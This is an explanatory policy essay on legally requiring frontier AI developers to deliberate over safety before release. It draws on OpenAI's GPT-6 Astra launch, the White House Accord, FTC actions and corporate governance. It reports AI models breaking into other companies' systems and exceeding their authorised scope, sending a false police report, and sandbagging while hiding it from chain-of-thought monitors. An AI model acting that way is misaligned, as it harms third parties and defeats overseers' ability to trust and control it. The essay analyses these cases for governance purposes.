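# How AI developers could be required to deliberate over a model's safety before deploying it

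## What a duty to deliberate is, and how a release decision is made now

A deliberation requirement obliges a developer to have named people weigh the evidence and objections concerning an AI model, and record their reasons, before deploying it. It would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. US state laws mostly identify these companies by the computing power used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

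Each time such a company has a new model ready, it makes a release decision about whether the model goes to outside users, when, and with what limits. The limits can matter as much as whether the model is released. A company can sell a model with some functions blocked for everyone, or for everyone except customers it has vetted. It can also limit the model to its own staff, which is called internal deployment, either before a release or instead of one.

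### From training to release

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

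The framework has two danger levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at the Critical level poses a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI also commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

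The procedure starts with automated tests. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. A model that reaches a preset score on a test may have reached a danger level. The company treats every result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better tools or prompting may draw out more later. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts or a study by an outside laboratory.

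If the model has crossed a threshold, the advisory group also considers a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each with protections, gives evidence on how well those work and assesses the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee has oversight. When the company releases the model, it also publishes a system card, a document on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

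A safety case is a more demanding kind of record. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a collection of test results, it requires the writer to state the claim and the steps leading to it, so a critic can point to the step that fails. OpenAI has been moving slowly towards safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's September 2026 guidelines described them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged the difficulty of making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered one phase of training and did not cover deployment.

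By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. The same post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser than the 2025 framework, where that group is responsible for assessing a deployment's safeguards. The wording alone doesn't show whether the group's role has changed or the drafting was careless.

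### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so its release in September 2026 relied on this procedure more than any earlier release had.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement did not yet classify the model, but OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent (carrying out tasks with software tools), and promised tests by government agencies and AI safety organisations.

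On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed more pauses. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did so partly because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the paper came out, and the company restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

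OpenAI did not fully halt work on Astra, as some training and testing continued throughout August under the stricter controls. It may still have complied with the framework, because the requirement to halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and because until September OpenAI had not found that Astra had reached the Critical level, only that it could not rule this out. But OpenAI alone judged both points. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, and two weeks later it judged Astra by a definition of Critical that matches the 2025 text almost word for word.

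OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the classification on 1 September. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI first cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI discounted this result because Astra's training data may have included those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new test, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

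OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) details the experiments that produced the strongest evidence. The company's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

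The security company Irregular, an outside evaluator, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical definition depends on hardened targets, this was evidence against the classification, or at least a reason to argue about it. Different targets and time limits might explain why the two findings differ. OpenAI published both in the same section of the card without reconciling them, and adopted the more cautious reading.

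Classifying Astra was probably the easier half of the decision. OpenAI also had to decide whether the model was safe enough to release, and it announced that it was on the same day, while a new round of attacks on the safeguards was still under way. Three results supported release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a simulation modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. By the time the card appeared, four private firms had tried to defeat the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

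OpenAI also published evidence that pointed the other way. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra had much more control over that text than its predecessor. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model did this covertly. This matters for a release decision because a low score on a danger test offers little reassurance if the model might be underperforming on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute examined the same question, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI replied that these failures came largely from tests in which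 it had ordered the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 1 September, OpenAI declined to say when Astra would be generally available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began a restricted release two days later. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw can be attacked. Only a small group of testers got the advanced functions at first. Wider access for defenders was to follow through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

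The card has only one sentence on who decided. It states that the internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the determination by "OpenAI leadership" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. It gives no names or dates and doesn't mention objections. OpenAI keeps the full report internal because parts of it could help attackers, which is a fair reason to withhold the technical details but not to withhold who agreed and who didn't. OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so a fuller record presumably exists, but outsiders can't tell whether it contains arguments or only a sign-off. They also can't tell this about the company's later decision to hold back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

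### Four questions

The term "deliberation requirement" has no settled legal meaning. Four questions serve here to decide whether a rule deserves the name:

1. Who must deliberate?
2. On what record?
3. Who can stop the release?
4. What follows if the company skips the step?

OpenAI's procedure does well on the first two questions. The framework assigns the work to identified bodies, though not to named people, and requires two written reports and a record of the reasoning. On the third, the executives who have the power to refuse a release also answer for the company's products and revenue, and a board committee oversees them. The procedure can still qualify, because a group that can only advise may still deliberate seriously, and executives who must answer its objections in writing are in a different position from those who never hear them. The procedure is weakest as a duty on the fourth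 question. Employees can report a violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but the company wrote the rule, can rewrite it, and decides what counts as a breach.

The four questions also distinguish a deliberation requirement from testing duties, disclosure duties and licensing. A testing duty requires a developer to produce evidence, and the ExploitBench score could satisfy it even if nobody discussed what the score meant. A disclosure duty requires only publication. OpenAI could have met one by publishing Irregular's result beside its own, as it did, without anyone having to say why the more alarming finding should prevail. Under a licence, an official grants or refuses permission, and the company's own reasoning matters only as far as it persuades the official. A deliberation requirement can leave the decision with the company,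 but the company must first hear the case against release and answer it in writing. A board acting in bad faith, with its mind already made up, could still satisfy all four questions.

Deliberation also varies with who takes part. Company experts and directors can deliberate among themselves, as OpenAI's documents describe, or outside experts or officials can join them. For Astra, outsiders mostly supplied evidence. Irregular and the AI Security Institute ran tests, and 14 external experts answered a survey that helped OpenAI set provisional danger scores for some of its biological tests. The framework allows but doesn't require the advisory group to seek independent opinions. Members of the public, who would bear much of the harm from a bad decision, could also deliberate, for instance in a panel chosen by lot. The framework's section on external participation commits OpenAI to informing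 the public but gives the public no part in the decision.

A company's habit can be turned into an obligation through company governance, law or purchasing. Governance covers a firm's charter, its board committees, the duties of its directors and its safety framework. A law can require the review itself, or require a company to publish a framework and then keep to it. Legal requirements of this general sort already shape what companies write. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Purchasing pressure comes from a government department, large customer, insurer or investor that refuses to deal with a developer that can't show that a review took place. The three routes differ most on the fourth question. A developer that breaks its own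 policy answers mainly to its own board, one that breaks a law can face a regulator or a court, and one that fails a buyer's condition loses the sale.

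## The case for leaving the review to the companies

Under self-regulation, each developer decides how to review its own models and how safe is safe enough. President Donald Trump favours this approach. On 29 September 2026 he praised AI companies for their "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The same day, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI of every kind.)

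The accord's supporters disagree on whether it is enough. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, stressed that it was only "a start". Two months later Amodei wrote that only a law could make compliance widespread, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

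### Why the companies might be the best reviewers

Companies know things about their models that regulators and other outsiders may not, as National Law Review points out in its analysis of the accord. OpenAI, for example, worried that Astra had trained on the flaws in ExploitBench. A government inspector could have raised the same worry, but would have needed OpenAI's data to settle it.

A company's own staff know the most about its model, which is a strong reason to have them do much of the review. It's a weaker reason to give the executives the last word, because the staff may disagree with them. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the expertise it needed, but its leaders didn't act on it.

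Another argument is that fixed rules go out of date quickly. Much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and by August 2026 the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A law with the same thresholds would have gone out of date just as quickly, and a legislature would probably have taken longer to amend it. Companies can also change their practices soon after a failure. By November, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had restructured its research systems to cut frontier models off from the live internet during training. It had also tested the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

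The argument that rules soon go out of date only works against rules that prescribe technical details. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may age considerably better than a rule on how to build a model. A deliberation requirement is the more durable kind of rule. Models changed enormously between 2023 and 2026, but a duty to hear the objections to a release and answer them in writing would have made as much sense at the end of that period as at the start.

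The signatories also appeal to reputation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Trump called the accord "morally binding", which Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* interprets as political, investor and reputational pressure to comply. A company whose model does serious harm may lose customers and investors, and may bring on the regulation it hoped to avoid. If these losses are large enough, a developer has a selfish reason to review its models carefully even if nobody forces it to.

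Anthropic's stock market listing is a rough test of this. Before the listing, the company had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts. It had also disclosed that one of its models sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Its draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares on 19 November, in what UA.News calls the largest public offering in history.

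Investors may have valued Anthropic's openness about the incidents, or thought the company more careful than its rivals. Either way, they had few alternatives with a clean record, since OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Concern for its reputation restrains a company most when customers and investors can move to a safer competitor, which is hard when several of the leading companies have the same problem.

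The case also depends on outsiders finding out what happened. Ars Technica found, according to Infobae, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some incidents. The people harmed may also not be customers. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, didn't happen because it had bought a bad product from OpenAI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions, and called for legal liability and regulation.

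Trump's own argument is mostly about growth and competition with China. He told reporters that the race to develop AI would have a winner and a loser, and promised never to "stifle" the technology. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made a more moderate case to Rugaber and colleagues. He said the accord balances regulation with the latitude that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. In other words, a company that must follow a fixed method may stop looking for a better one. That would be a serious problem with detailed rules, but a much smaller one with a duty to write down reasons.

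### What the White House Accord contains

The accord consists of four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes each one. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates for carrying them out, which the White House announced on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date announced on 3 December |
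|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
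| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of the four layers mentions the release decision. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but nobody has to decide whether a model with working controls is safe enough to sell, or explain that decision. The board committee has to ensure that the company fixes problems, and a determined committee might read that as authority to delay a release. But National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't prescribe how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

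The standard for the audit is also weak. An auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with undemanding controls could pass if they worked as designed. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who said that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

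National Law Review lists other omissions. The accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, test methods, or what auditors must report. Companies don't have to publish the results. No federal agency supervises compliance, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it. A company can also choose and pay its own auditor. According to National Law Review, such an auditor can still do a meaningful review, but its credibility will depend on safeguards that the accord doesn't supply.

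The December dates are an improvement because people can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year, though it's harder to check whether the auditor has seen anything important. The date for the board committee is only a goal, and CNA doesn't list a date for the first audit report.

The accord's effect will vary between companies. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, already had its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety, so the accord may add little there apart from a regular audit. It could matter more at a company with fewer such bodies. But it doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who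 attended the meeting without signing.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. This could reduce the vagueness, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that it may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

The accord says it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. National Law Review suggests the accord could be more important as a model for such a law than as a set of promises. On that view, Congress would require controls, audits and a board committee, regulators would set minimum standards for auditors, and companies and evaluators would work out most of the technical details. This arrangement would keep much of the appeal of self-regulation but would no longer be voluntary.

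### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The accord has a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test their models' security internally and externally, work towards sharing information, and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. More companies joined later.

FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes how the companies' commitments had fared by November 2024. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review had found some progress on several of them, including cybersecurity and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies had more to do on publicly reporting what their systems could do and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. After Trump's election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they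 would keep their pledges, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

This is moderately good news for self-regulation. But FedScoop points out that the companies might have done some of this work without any commitments, so we can't tell from the progress how much the commitments achieved. The results were also weaker on the commitments that would have let outsiders check up on the companies. A duty to record reasons could have the same problem if nobody outside the company can ask for the record.

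OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company can restrain itself. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the model's public release, which was planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on television that the company was pacing its progress and needed to be able to make "very confident safety cases". OpenAI's leaders describe the pause as voluntary. According to reports that Basu cites, the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time. Advocates of self-regulation say that companies will act on bad internal test results before the public can use a model, and OpenAI did so here.

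The timing makes the case less clear-cut. OpenAI shelved the model less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in, and a day before its president signed the accord at the White House. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been very bad for business as well as dangerous. Executives had reportedly brushed aside the earlier warnings before any such scandal occurred. An advocate of self-regulation can reply that the company's concern for its reputation worked as it should, and that seems partly right. But it worked after another company's systems had been broken into, and with a model capable of much worse, there might not be time to learn from the first incident.

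Anthropic, by contrast, changed the promise itself. It had pledged to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

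The old pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what competitors did. It would have applied even in a close race, when a company has the most to lose by stopping. The change is still defensible, because if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models may end up with developers who take fewer precautions. But Anthropic could remove the pledge without anyone's permission, and no outside body could hold the company to the earlier version.

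Even so, Anthropic later paused some work. On 30 November Amodei announced that it was postponing the first and most expensive phase of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that he attributed the delay to stricter safety requirements and said that no incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the pause if it wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

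Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and then paused anyway. I think its leaders take the risks seriously and want to keep their discretion. That may turn out fine while those leaders are in charge and the company can afford the delay, but competitors, customers and the public can't predict the next decision from the policy. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders seem to accept some of this. Grande reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) that both companies' leaders cited their own voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules.

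### Whether the law can punish a broken promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and a voluntary promise can become the basis for a deception case once a company makes it in public. The common objection that promises made under self-regulation bind nobody overlooks this.

If a developer tells customers that it releases no model until an internal group has reviewed the safeguards, and then skips the review, the FTC could bring a deception case. It would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions, but not that any law required the review. Even without such a promise, the agency can bring an unfairness case if it can show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid,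 and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury.

The deception theory would work best for promises about procedure, because it's fairly easy to establish whether a group met or a report exists. It's much harder to prove that a company failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the wording in OpenAI's framework, or that its controls weren't "robust", the wording in the accord. A developer could therefore make its promises specific if it wanted to be accountable, but would keep them vague if it wanted to avoid liability.

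The theory is also hard to apply to promises that a company withdraws. Anthropic openly replaced its pause pledge, and a customer who reads the new policy has no obvious ground to claim that the company deceived them about it. Because consumer law mostly holds companies to what they have chosen to say, a developer can further reduce its legal risk by promising very little, unless a separate law makes it publish a safety framework.

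The FTC's remedies are fairly weak too. Its investigations can lead to civil penalties, as ABC News notes in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally gets an order against the conduct and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main shortcut for recovering consumers' money in court. Orders can still be a burden, since many last 20 years and some require regular outside assessments. A company that broke a voluntary promise could therefore end up with a binding duty, but probably only after the model had been in use for a long time.

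The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the accord was signed, that it is investigating the industry. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each demand more than 50 pages long. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the agency asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials would be useful for a deception case, because the agency could compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Infobae reported that by 4 November the FTC had announced no action against either company.

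It's unclear how strictly the agency will enforce these promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies must answer for harm done by their chatbots. But he also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy for the Trump administration, and the administration prefers to let companies police themselves. That preference has limits, since in October the Force ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, which went beyond anything in the accord.

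State governments can bring similar cases without waiting for the FTC. On 14 October a group of states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. In November California filed a suit that bears more directly on release decisions. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards, and cites the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. If California wins, OpenAI and its competitors will have a much stronger reason to do what their safety documents promise, but also a reason to promise less in them.

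## The case for binding directors through company law

Consumer-protection law mostly holds a developer to what it has told the public, so a developer can limit its obligations by saying less. Company law applies to the people who run the developer. It could require directors to review a model's safety before release, regardless of what the company has told the public, and stop executives from dropping the review when it becomes inconvenient.

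A corporation's directors choose and oversee the chief executive. Anthropic explained in a 2023 account of its governance that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. A clause in the company's charter is harder to change than a company policy, which managers can usually rewrite. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a charter amendment normally needs a board resolution and a stockholder vote. A charter could forbid the company to release a frontier model until a named committee had heard the case against release and answered it in writing.

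Directors are good candidates for deliberating over a model's safety because they have access to the company's internal evidence and can overrule executives who want to launch the model. A company can also adopt a clause requiring its directors to deliberate without waiting for a legislature. The main worry is that directors depend on whoever can replace them.

### What every Delaware board already owes

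Delaware directors have a duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid doctors for referrals. The argument that it covers model safety goes like this:

1. Directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, including having some system that brings serious problems to their attention.
2. They breach this duty if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.
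3. Courts look hardest at "mission critical" risks, meaning those central to the company's business.
4. For a frontier developer, the safety of its models is a mission critical risk.
5. So its board must have a way to learn of dangers in its models, and must respond to warnings.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the first two premises in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The third comes from *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject, even though the company made nothing but ice cream. The court let the stockholders' suit go ahead. In 2021 a lower court also allowed a suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX to go ahead, after two crashes had killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million.

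The fourth premise seems right. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models about as heavily as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, and Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of catastrophic risks.

Existing company law may not constrain directors much, because Delaware courts distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. After hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020, its stockholders sued the directors. The court treated cybersecurity as mission critical but dismissed the case in 2022 because the directors hadn't let the company break any law and the plaintiffs hadn't shown bad faith. A board that releases a risky but lawful model could probably rely on the same defence. If a statute required the company to follow its safety framework, directors who knowingly let it ignore the framework would be in a much worse position.

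There are several other reasons why plaintiffs rarely win these cases. They have to show that directors knew they were failing in their duty, since carelessness isn't enough. The claim belongs to the company, so stockholders must either ask the board to sue or give specific reasons why the board couldn't judge that request fairly. They have to do this before they can use the court's powers to obtain evidence, so they usually rely on documents requested from the company. In 2025 Delaware limited those requests mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers.

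That last change makes a written record of deliberation more important, because stockholders' lawyers would want to see any objections the board heard before a release. This gives directors a reason to take objections seriously, but also to keep the minutes bland.

The duty of oversight is a weak way to require deliberation. It requires a reporting system, and a board that received regular safety briefings would probably satisfy it without discussing any particular model. Any damages go to the company, not to the people the model harmed.

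### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have much more legal room to delay a lucrative model than directors of an ordinary company, who have to worry about whether the delay serves stockholders.

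Public benefit corporation status allows directors to put public benefit ahead of profit but doesn't force them to. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the status doesn't make directors directly accountable to the public. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and Delaware's statute protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

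Anthropic's stock market listing made it much easier to bring such a suit. Stockholders of a private public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue over the balance. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, based on shares outstanding. A 2% stake would therefore have cost around $22 billion, while a campaign group with wealthy donors could afford $2 million. The group would still have to overcome the statute's protection for directors.

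### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit controls the public benefit corporation that sells OpenAI's models. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to object when it reorganised in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Delaware obtained. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains similar terms in more detail.

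The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. Its first version, in May 2024, included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By September OpenAI had replaced it with a four-member group without him: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Under the 2025 conditions, the chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see its papers.

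The committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. The California memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This goes much further than the White House Accord, whose board committee has no stated power to stop anything.

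But neither document says that the committee must vote on each model, hear objections or record its reasons. The committee has the power to deliberate about a release but no clear duty to do so. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, the sentence on who approved the launch mentions OpenAI's leadership but not the committee.

Under another condition, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. Directors would usually balance the two, so the condition gives a director who wants to stop a profitable model a good answer to angry investors. However, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and an executive could sincerely argue that a quick release serves it. Directors could also disagree on whether a particular dispute is about safety or business.

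The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. The nonprofit's board appoints and removes the company's directors, and it also controls its own committees. OpenAI must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but doesn't need the state's consent. The two boards can also overlap heavily, because Delaware required only two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. So most of the people who could weaken the committee may also oversee the company's revenue.

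Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality, so the public can't check how forceful the committee has been in private.

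The two attorneys general are the main outside enforcers. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California can take disputes over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter. State officials don't need OpenAI's share price to rise, which makes them better placed than most stockholders to enforce a safety duty. California's November lawsuit over the safety of OpenAI's models suggests that the state is willing to fight the company. But the memorandum also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California and emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue it brings, so the state has an economic interest in the company's success.

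A stock market listing could strain the arrangement. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) in June that the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms if the structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside trust the power to elect some of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the design as the company's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Five trustees hold this power through a special class of stock, Class T, which has almost no financial value. Under the plan, the number of directors they elect would grow to a majority of the board.

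The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported another appointment in October. The trustees can request information from the company, but it can withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

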